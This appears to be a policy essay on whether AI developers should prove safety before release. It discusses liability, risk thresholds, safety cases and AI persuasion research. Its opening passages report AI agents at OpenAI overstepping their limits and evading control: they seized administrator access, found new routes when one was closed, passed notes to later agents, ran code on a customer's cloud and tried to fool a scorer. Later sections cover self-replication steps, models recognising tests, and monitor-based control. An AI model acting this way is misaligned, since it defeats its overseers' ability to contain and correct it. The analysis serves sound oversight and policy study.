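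In late June, agents gained administrator-level control of a shared system at OpenAI and kept it for more than a week. When OpenAI closed that route, other agents found a different one within days. Agents also left notes that reached agents OpenAI launched later, so a project could continue after the run that started it had ended. But the models depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, and the attack on Hugging Face faded once many of the runs had ended. OpenAI had trouble noticing the agents, which is a different problem from being unable to switch them off. A company would have much less time to notice if its agents could move to computers outside its control.

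**Self-replication.** To replicate itself, a model would need to obtain a copy of its own parameters, buy or steal enough computing power to run them, and avoid detection. The agents at OpenAI did part of this when they ran code on a cloud service that an outside customer had rented. But running a frontier model there would be much harder than running a small program, because it takes large amounts of specialised hardware. RepliBench, a set of tests that UK AISI published in April 2025, covered many of the steps. The models of the time could rent computing power and copy parameters out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly. Those models are now well over a year old, so the conclusion may not hold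 for the agents of late 2026.

An agent running on an open-weight model would not have to steal the model's parameters, because anyone can download them. Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed models, but no developer could shut down every copy of such an agent.

Claims about automated AI research go beyond the public evidence. Amodei and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have warned that such research may be close or already beginning. The UN panel's July report foresees self-improving AI over time. It also found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to Business Standard. But an agent that can work for longer can't necessarily judge which experiments are worth running or whether a surprising result is real.

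METR's investigation is a small example of what AI can and can't yet do in research. Its GPT-5.6 Sol agents went through more than a thousand very long records in six days and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, using about $400,000 in computing credits. The investigators could not have covered the material in that time without them. But the agents missed a large amount of data in an early chart, reported nonexistent differences between two datasets, and often failed to pick out the most important findings. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

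The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a similar record. Working together, they reached technical milestones that METR doubts a single agent of similar ability could have reached, but by July 13 they had not found a general way to fool the scorer. Newer models may do better at both kinds of work. People inside the companies are best placed to know, because the companies have records of how much research their models now do and how often someone has to correct it.

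## Which other security risks are on the lists?

Official and expert lists of AI dangers also include mass manipulation, concentration of power, military use and sudden economic disruption. Developers test for these less often than they test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. Researchers can measure how persuasive a model is, but the other three dangers depend mostly on who uses AI and for what, which developers can't learn by testing one model before release.

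### Mass manipulation

The Bletchley signatories, the EU and China have acknowledged manipulation as a danger. A government, a political campaign or a fraudster could use a model to hold separate conversations with millions of people, which used to require an enormous staff. A misaligned model could also try to persuade the people who audit it, which would make loss of control more likely.

The best recent evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). The team, which includes several UK AISI staff, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among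 people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public and about 13 for the AI models. Many later returned, practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by about four points.

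The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them, so its advantage seems to come largely from making more claims. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants also couldn't tell when they were being misled, since their suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

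Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who moved opinion by 6.9 points, about half as much as the AI. In a separate experiment, canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for years. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence relative to a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. But the canvassers had to type, and they might do better face to face.

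None of the experiments measured votes. The participants had volunteered for paid online studies, but a campaign would have to find voters willing to chat for 14 minutes and compete with whatever the other side told them. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

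If a campaign got 5 percent of voters to have such a conversation, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.6 points at first, falling to about 0.1 points some months later. That might matter in a very close race if the conversations took place just before the vote, but it is much less than the headline result suggests. But a developer that slanted its own chatbot would already have an audience, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

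### Concentration of power

A slanted chatbot is one way AI could concentrate power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if only rich companies, campaigns and states can afford the most persuasive models, existing inequalities of influence will grow. Equal access wouldn't solve the problem, because the companies that supply the models could still decide which positions the models argue for.

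AI could also weaken an old check on power. Rulers and company heads depend on soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse an order or report a crime. If AI did most of the work these people do, fewer of them would be there to refuse or report.

Wasil and colleagues include an "unprecedented concentration of power" among the risks that a regulator might ask developers to control, and the UN's scientific panel also treats it as a major danger. The panel's evidence is mainly about how much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, which shows who could dominate AI but not whether anyone has gained unchecked power from it. Open-weight models work against concentration because they trail the best closed ones by only months, and so does cheap persuasion, which could help a small charity compete with a richer rival.

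### Military and nuclear use

Military use is missing from most of the official lists, partly because several of the bodies that wrote them covered only civil AI. The main acknowledgements of military risks come from the nuclear powers. Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms* reports that in May 2024 an American official said the United States had committed itself to human control of nuclear weapons and invited China and Russia to do the same.

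That November, presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The two countries had not made this statement before. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to hand control to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

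The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information used to make it. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) explains how AI could contribute to an unintended launch even if a person gives the order. It might process information faster than anyone can check, or introduce an error that spreads unnoticed from one system to another. A president could then decide to launch because of a false warning. American policy at the time went somewhat further than the joint statement and called for human involvement in "informing and executing" such decisions, according to Liang's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024).

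An AI agent outside a nuclear command network could also start a crisis by interfering with it. The government under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes this scenario and two experts' proposals for preventing it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants the United States and China to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the term for different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has officially endorsed the proposals.

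In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. These arrangements have no enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

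Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go beyond the 2024 statement by covering conventional operations too, but it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that day, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI. The 2024 statement therefore appears to remain the two countries' clearest written commitment on AI and nuclear weapons.

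There is little evidence on how likely any of this is. Armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and recommend targets, but they keep secret what AI they connect to nuclear command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with war games. In a study from King's College London, advanced models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 percent of simulated crises, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, so the exact figure is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American arms-control officials, also describes models as more trigger-happy than people in such games. These results are a good reason not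 to let a chatbot advise a president in a crisis. But they are a poor guide to how a system would perform at sorting radar data, which is a more likely military use.

### Economic shock

Many official lists mention job losses, but an economic shock is more sudden. Employers usually take years to reorganise around a new technology, which gives workers time to retrain and governments time to respond. If a new model could do whole jobs, and thousands of employers adopted it within a few months, many people might lose their income at once. Governments that rely on taxing wages would lose revenue just as more people needed help.

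In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report found no effect on overall employment, so there was little sign of such a shock then. But a sudden change might not show up in employment figures beforehand, so they can't be used to tell which of the UN panel's very different economic forecasts is right.

Capability tests give some warning of which jobs are exposed. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour, and a widely available model raised about three times as much money as they did. The researchers note that organisations could use AI to replace professional persuaders in text-based campaigns, not just assist them. But a fundraising firm might still want people who can knock on doors, and the experiment can't show how many canvassers would lose their jobs.

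### What could a test before release detect?

A release test can show what a model does when given a task, but not how many people will use the model, what they will use it for, or how many similar models they could use instead. The table applies this distinction to the main risks on the lists.

| Risk | What a test can measure | What it misses | Most suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and cyber attacks | Help with the steps of an attack | Attackers' resources, victims' defences | Release test |
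| Loss of control | Dangerous abilities, some misbehaviour | How well the company confines its agents | Tests that begin before release |
| Mass manipulation | Persuasiveness, false claims, willingness to deceive | How many people the model reaches | Release test, plus rules for campaigns and platforms |
| Military and nuclear use | Errors, behaviour in simulations | What armed forces connect the model to | Military safety rules, international agreements |
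| Concentration of power | Political slant | Who owns and controls the leading systems | Competition law, limits on state power |
| Economic shock | Which tasks the model can do | How fast employers adopt it | Social insurance, monitoring of adoption |

The persuasion experiments could almost serve as a release test already. An evaluator could compare a new model with skilled humans, count its false claims and check whether limits on its speed and message length make it less persuasive. The EU's code of practice already asks signatories to assess harmful manipulation. Deciding what counts as failing would be harder, because the skills that raise money for Save the Children could also raise money for a fraud, and a cap on persuasiveness would restrict both. A limit on deception is easier to justify, but evaluators would have to measure deception separately, since a dishonest model can be just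 as persuasive as an honest one.

War on the Rocks recommends that governments estimate the probability of an accidental nuclear launch for the whole command system, including its AI, and keep it below an agreed limit. This is close to affirmative safety, but the armed forces would have to provide the evidence. A civilian regulator that tests commercial models could not provide that evidence for them, and a model built for the military might never be released. A release test could still help with the danger of an agent attacking a command network, because it can measure a model's hacking ability.

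Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators set risk thresholds for concentration of power and economic shock, as they would for biological weapons. This is the weakest part of their proposal. They define an economic shock as one that comes "without adequate societal preparations", but a developer can't prove that a legislature will prepare, and it can't control its rivals. If five companies each had a model that could replace the same tenth of office workers, refusing to approve one model would save very few jobs, because employers would buy another. Each model could therefore pass a test of its marginal risk even though the five together caused the shock.

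A regulator could slow such a shock by limiting how fast the whole industry advances, but that would be a decision about the economy rather than about any one model. Test results would still be useful if developers had to disclose them. For example, if a labour ministry learned in March that a model due in June could do most of an accountant's work, it would have three months to prepare.

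## Why require proof beforehand instead of penalties afterwards?

Most products can be sold without prior approval. If a ladder collapses, the injured person can sue the manufacturer, which gives manufacturers a reason to build sound ladders. The case for requiring proof of safety beforehand is that an AI disaster might leave no victim able to identify who was responsible and no responsible party able to pay, and lawsuits depend on both.

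### Harm that nobody can undo or pay for

The threat of having to pay damages might make an AI company more careful even about harm that no payment could compensate, such as a million deaths from a virus that its model helped attackers engineer. So irreversible harm alone isn't a reason to reject liability, but it makes learning from accidents far more dangerous. Manufacturers learned to make safer ladders from many small accidents, whereas the first AI catastrophe could be the one everyone wanted to prevent.

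Deterrence also depends on how much a company has to lose. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four considerations: whether officials or companies know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits the typical accident, but that serious hazards to health or the environment need safety rules.

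*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one, because they can't lose more than they have. The same logic applies to a frontier developer. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is $1 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It would refuse to spend $300 million on a precaution that removed the risk entirely, even though society would be $700 million better off if it did.

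Let *x* be the amount a company spends on care and *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. Society is best served when the company minimizes *x + p(x)L*, where *L* is the damage from an accident. A company with assets *A* that cares only about its average profit minimizes *x + p(x)A* instead. If *A* is smaller than *L*, the company spends too little on care.

These figures are invented, and nobody can reliably estimate the real probability. But in this example the developer bears a tenth of the expected loss whatever the probability is, because its share depends only on its wealth and the size of the damage. A richer developer would bear a larger share. However, much of a developer's market value comes from investors' hopes for future sales, and the disaster might end those hopes.

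Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose a precaution costs $80 million and halves the risk. If the developer had to pay for any harm it caused, the precaution would cut its expected loss from $100 million to $50 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it. If the precaution counted as proper care under a negligence rule, it would remove the whole expected loss, so the developer would buy it. The developer still wouldn't buy the $300 million precaution, which costs more than the loss it would avoid. A court would also have to decide afterwards what proper care had been, for a technology with few settled standards.

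Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy, and most American states already require it of drivers. According to Shavell, it works well if the insurer can see how careful its customer is and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't, a fully insured company has even less reason to take care than an uninsured one. So an insurer of frontier models would need much the same tests as a regulator, and it might not be able to pay $1 trillion either. Shavell also considers safety rules that a company must satisfy before it starts, which is close to an approval requirement, but he warns that their quality depends on how well the authority can write them.

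### Hidden information

A company can also escape liability because nobody knows it was responsible. Hugging Face, for example, did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI told it. Responsibility for a biological attack would be even harder to establish, because the victims would have to show that the attacker used a model, which model it was, and perhaps that the attack would have failed without it.

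Yet hidden information also counts against regulation. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell treats the regulator's imperfect knowledge as the main weakness of safety rules. If developers understand their models better than officials do, officials may demand the wrong precautions, and it may be wiser to let developers choose their own and pay damages for their mistakes. Affirmative safety is meant to avoid this problem by making the developer assemble the evidence. Officials then have to judge an argument, which is easier than discovering the risk themselves. But the developer, which wants its model to be found safe, still decides which experiments to run.

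Liability is also usually cheaper to run. Courts examine a company's conduct only after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator must also examine companies that never harm anyone. Shavell (2012) later showed in a simple model that the negligence rule therefore inherently costs less to enforce than regulation. This saving matters less for a few dozen frontier models a year than for millions of drivers.

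Shavell concludes that using both regulation and liability is generally best. For AI, that would mean checking for catastrophic risks before release and leaving a company liable for data leaks and other ordinary harms afterwards. Rules alone would not make the company pay for the harm its products still cause, so it might engage in too much risky activity even if it obeyed every rule.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make mistakes, and that the resulting uncertainty discourages companies from doing useful things. They also argue that clear safety standards could encourage innovation, and that in some situations a company that met them should be exempt from lawsuits. Developers would welcome this exemption, but it would be bad for the public at present because nobody yet knows how often a dangerous model would pass the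 safety tests.

### Competition and self-restraint

A developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to do it alone. Lawsuits are a weak remedy because a penalty years later has to outweigh the immediate rewards of being first. A rule that applied to every frontier developer would let each take precautions without falling behind, at least in the countries that adopted it.

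Anthropic's record supports this argument. Wasil and colleagues cited the company's 2023 safety policy as a good example, because Anthropic had promised not to develop models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse until it could protect them from theft. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic can reasonably defend this change, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But anyone who accepts that defence must also accept that voluntary promises are hard to keep in a race, even for a company that has built its reputation on safety.

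OpenAI's conduct that autumn is evidence to the contrary. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. No law or court order required this. The company gave up sales in a close race, which is much stronger evidence of self-restraint than a promise.

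It is less clear how far this restraint would extend to other dangers. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. It also acted two months after the Hugging Face break-in, while members of Congress were proposing powers to shut models down. A company has less reason to withhold a model that serves its customers well and endangers only other people. Outsiders also don't know what result OpenAI would have considered good enough, and OpenAI could change its mind.

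Even without a legal requirement, the government can still restrict a model. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes how the US government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 on June 12, after another company told officials about a way around the model's safeguards. The directive effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. Sexton wants compulsory vetting partly because it would be more predictable, but concedes that giving a federal agency authority over releases would also create opportunities for political interference.

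### How low should the risk be?

Wasil and colleagues propose that a regulator name the risks it cares about and set a threshold for each. The developer would then have to show that its activities keep every risk below its threshold, using tests of the model's behaviour and evidence about the model's inner workings and training and the company's own practices. The table groups the paper's eight sample thresholds by size, and its last two columns show what would happen if companies released 50 models a year and each one exactly met its threshold.

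| Sample threshold | Risks | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; widespread loss of control; other major threats to national security | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Misinformation; increased bias and discrimination | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Concentration of power; economic shock | 4.9% | 39% |

The last two columns are necessary because the sample thresholds have no time period. A 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would be reassuring per century but not per release. If there are 50 releases in a year and each carries that risk, the chance of no disaster is 0.999^50, or about 95.1 percent, which leaves a 4.9 percent chance of at least one disaster that year.

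The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If the models shared the same weakness, they would tend to fail together, and the total risk would be lower. The total risk could be higher if a model became more dangerous over time as users found new ways to exploit it.

It is also unclear whether each threshold applies to a company or to a model. Wasil and colleagues write that a developer must show that "its development and deployment practices" keep the risk low enough, which could mean one limit per company. The total risk allowed would then rise with the number of companies. A regulator could avoid this by starting with a yearly limit for the whole industry. To keep the chance of a disaster below 1 in 10,000 a year with 50 expected releases, it could let each model add no more than about 1 in 500,000.

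Wasil and colleagues offer their numbers only as illustrations, but their labels show how easily a probability can mislead when it has no time period. They describe 1 in 1,000 as "somewhat unlikely", yet they also report that an international standard for electronic safety systems classes any failure more likely than 1 in 1,000 per year as "frequent".

### Reactors, medicines and aircraft

The paper's main precedent is nuclear power, but its description of the US safety standard needs correcting. In the main text, Wasil and colleagues write that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes power plants keep the risk of fatalities from reactor accidents below 0.1 percent. They explain in a footnote that this means 0.1 percent of certain other risks that Americans face, which is a much lower limit. The commission's goal is to keep a plant neighbour's chance of being killed promptly in a reactor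 accident below 0.1 percent of their chance of dying in any other kind of accident. If one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the goal works out at one in two million a year.

The commission adopted this figure in 1986 as a goal to guide its regulation. To get a licence for a plant, a company has to satisfy detailed requirements for the plant's design, equipment and staff, but doesn't have to prove that the plant meets a single numerical target. So nuclear power is a good precedent for placing the burden of proof on the company, but a weaker one for basing approval on a probability. Engineers can also use records of a reactor's pumps and valves to estimate how often it will fail, while nobody has comparable records for the parts of an AI model.

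Drug approval is the most persuasive example of requiring proof beforehand. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because its distributor had not shown that it was safe. She didn't have to prove that the drug caused birth defects, as it did in thousands of children in other countries.

A medicine acts on the body of the person who takes it, so researchers can give it to volunteers and count the side effects. But a model's worst effects would fall on people who never used it, and would depend on what an attacker tried to do. Even a large medical trial could not directly confirm that a side effect was as rare as 1 in 100,000, because researchers would need about 300,000 patients without a single case to be 95 percent confident.

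The same agency can also be slow to approve products. Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia began using it. A similar delay would outlast several generations of AI models.

Aircraft makers have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell a new design. Flying has become extremely safe, partly because investigators also study every crash and manufacturers correct what went wrong. A crash kills at most a few hundred people, so the industry can learn this way without risking a global catastrophe. Aviation also shows how approval can fail. American regulators let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. AI regulators would be tempted to rely on developers' staff in a similar way, because most of the experts work for the developers.

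American carmakers certify their own vehicles, although Sexton also lists cars among the products that the United States vets before they reach the public. The regulator tests some vehicles once they are on sale and can order a recall. Car safety is therefore a precedent for binding standards without prior approval, although nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

### Acting before the evidence is in

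Medicines, aircraft and cars had all killed people before governments regulated them strictly, although commercial nuclear plants in the United States needed a federal licence from the start. With AI, governments risk acting either too early or too late, a problem known as the evidence dilemma. In 2024, a group of 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford argued that policymakers who pursue "highly committal policy" should have strong evidence of the risks behind it.

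Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the evidence available to governments is skewed, partly because companies choose what to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, for instance, the company never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a harm without precedent leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it was destroyed on its tenth. Casper and colleagues also described how tobacco and oil companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. They noted that five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and that the 2024 article didn't disclose these ties.

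Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they think weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They found that, as of February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute to study AI risks.

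An approval requirement combines a process rule, the developer's duty to test its model and write a safety case, with a substantive rule, the regulator's power to refuse the release. Casper and colleagues therefore provide strong support for the first half of affirmative safety but only qualified support for the second, even though David Krueger co-wrote both papers.

The two camps have since moved closer together. In 2025 Bommasani's group published a fuller statement, this time listing its members' commercial ties. The group acknowledged the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, and recommended testing before release, more public disclosure and legal protection for independent researchers. It also suggested that governments decide in advance which evidence should trigger which response. A legislature could then enact an approval requirement now that would take effect only once a model passed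 a stated test, such as helping beginners complete the laboratory work described earlier. People who disagree about when that will happen could still support the same law. But the trigger would have to come early enough to leave time to act, and someone would have to run the test honestly.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that people will misuse AI, but they think governments should concentrate on making society harder to damage. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the uncertainty about AI is too great for anyone to calculate whether a restriction does more good than harm. A licensing system might prevent a disaster, but it might also leave a few companies supplying everyone, so that a flaw in one model would expose every product that relied on it.

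They argue that when it is unclear whether a policy would help or harm, governments should choose measures that will help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. Better-protected software and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials are useful against an attacker who has an approved model, a stolen one, a foreign one or none at all. A licensing system instead relies mostly on a single barrier. Malicious developers can ignore it, and if a regulator wrongly approves a model, a country that relied on approval has little other protection.

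Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and predictions of AI catastrophe are controversial. Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, describes how the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later removed many of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Tools that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

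The follow-up also argues that restrictions gain only a few months before open-weight models catch up, so the priority should be preparing for that moment. This is a strong argument against relying on approval alone, but a weaker one against requiring approval at all, partly because governments haven't built the resilience it calls for. A country that chose resilience over an approval requirement might end up with neither. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that official efforts to build resilience have been "underwhelming", and blame the difficulty of getting many agencies and legislators to work together.

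Delaying a release by months is also useful because some defences take that long to prepare. A hospital, for example, can't replace its old software in a week. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time, and they regard such tests as a fairly mild intervention. They therefore disagree with advocates of affirmative safety mostly about whether the tests should be compulsory and whether a regulator should be able to refuse a release.

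The argument from liberty also counts against releasing a dangerous model, because the developer exposes other people to a risk that they haven't accepted and that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention "extraordinary" partly because it bypasses the normal processes of government. A law passed after public debate would not do this, though the directive against Fable 5 arguably did.

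Other critics dispute that AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects, among other claims, the prediction that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. The speed of adoption matters a great deal for jobs but less for misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for businesses to adopt a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this, and base their view of misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. A forum essay, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that their policy conclusions may be right because AI is abnormal, since a country that slows its own developers may also slow its defences.

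Resilience is less effective against loss of control. Hugging Face's defences stopped the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew about it, which favours resilience. But agents were still active inside OpenAI's own network, where no outside defender could reach them. Only the developer can show that it has properly confined its agents, and better security at hospitals and banks doesn't give the developer a reason to do so.

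The principle of choosing policies that do little harm if they are wrong also supports some checks before release. A regulator that wrongly delays a model can approve it later, though people lose some benefits in the meantime, whereas a company can't undo the damage from a model it wrongly released. Mistaken open-weight releases are the hardest to correct. On Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasoning, the case for requiring proof is therefore strongest for open-weight models, even though they value open models for encouraging competition and safety research.

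## Can developers prove today that a system is safe?

Developers can show fairly convincingly that some models are too weak to carry out a particular attack. That argument no longer works for the most capable models, and nobody has found another that could show the risk of a major cyberattack to be below 1 in 100,000, the sample threshold given earlier. This is difficult partly because ruling out a rare failure takes an enormous number of tests, and partly because models increasingly recognise tests and reveal less of their reasoning.

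### How a safety case works

A safety case starts from a claim, for example, that a model is safe enough to offer to the public on certain terms. The developer breaks this into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test, then supports each with evidence. Together, the narrower claims must imply the main one. Good test results aren't a safety case unless someone explains why they mean the model won't cause a disaster.

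Buhl and colleagues trace safety cases to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to satisfy regulators by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules didn't make a company think about everything that could go wrong. A safety case is supposed to make the company think about this, and the reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the company's argument succeeds.

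The case must also state the conditions under which it holds. In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, customers can use the model only through the developer's service, and the developer allows for a year of improvements in the prompts and software that people build around the model. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they are, and a bad one can give false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, proposed "risk cases" instead, so that people would look for ways the system could fail. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes using both. The developer would argue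 that its system is safe, independent experts would argue that it is dangerous, and the regulator would decide, much as a court does.

### Four arguments about one cyber risk

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds, which they illustrate with reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond. He may be an infant who can't walk (inability), he may be in jail (control), he may be honest (trustworthiness), or the head of a security firm may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference).

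Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model won't let a small criminal gang shut down a hospital's network. In an inability argument, the developer would claim that the model couldn't do this even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at GovAI and UK AISI, lays out the steps. The developer describes how the attack might happen, devises harmless "proxy tasks" for its stages, decides how to test the model on them, and connects the results to the main claim. Here the tasks might be to find a flaw in a copy of the hospital's software, write code that exploits it, and take over a simulated network.

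If the model fails all of these tasks, even after the developer has trained it on human demonstrations, it probably can't carry out the real attack. The argument is stronger if the model also fails easier versions, because this leaves a margin of safety for improvements after release.

When a model fails a test, it can be hard to tell whether it lacks the ability being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63 percent on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge in biology, well below the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. But the model had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, the score rose to 90 percent.

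Astra's developer couldn't use an inability argument about the hospital, because the model has solved Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardened test network. The developer could instead make a control argument, that safeguards would prevent the attack even though the model is capable of it. Filters might block the gang's requests, a second model might monitor the conversation, and staff might close suspicious accounts. Testers would then have to attack these safeguards as determined criminals would. A control argument fails if the model is open-weight or someone steals its parameters, because anyone who has the parameters can run the model without the safeguards.

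In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would refuse to help the gang even if every filter failed. The developer would need to test the model's behaviour in many different situations, then explain why it would behave the same way in untested ones. Clymer and colleagues think that making a strong argument of this kind for advanced systems will probably require fundamental research advances.

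In a deference argument, a trusted AI adviser examines the model and reports that it is safe. Developers may need this kind of argument if AI systems grow too complex for people to assess. But they must first show that the adviser is trustworthy, which is the previous problem again. OpenAI already uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a monitor and judge in some of Astra's tests, and agents running on that model took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

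Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on arguments from inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness and eventually on deference. OpenAI seems to be moving through this sequence quickly. It now calls Astra's alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. For that risk, the company is relying mainly on a trustworthiness argument, which researchers don't yet know how to make well.

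A developer can also make a sound argument that leaves out some dangers. In traditional engineering, people identify every hazard before a system operates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this infeasible for AI, because testers discover new capabilities and risks only when they try a system in conditions close to real use.

### Where the evidence can come from

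Wasil and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Safety Cases*, distinguish evidence about a model's behaviour, its internal workings, its training and the company itself. Behavioural evidence is the most familiar, and is more convincing when the tests are numerous, varied and similar to real use. In a sandwiching experiment, a novice trains a model by giving feedback on its answers, and an expert then checks whether the model has learned the task or only how to satisfy the novice. This is useful practice for a future in which people may have to supervise models that know much more than they do.

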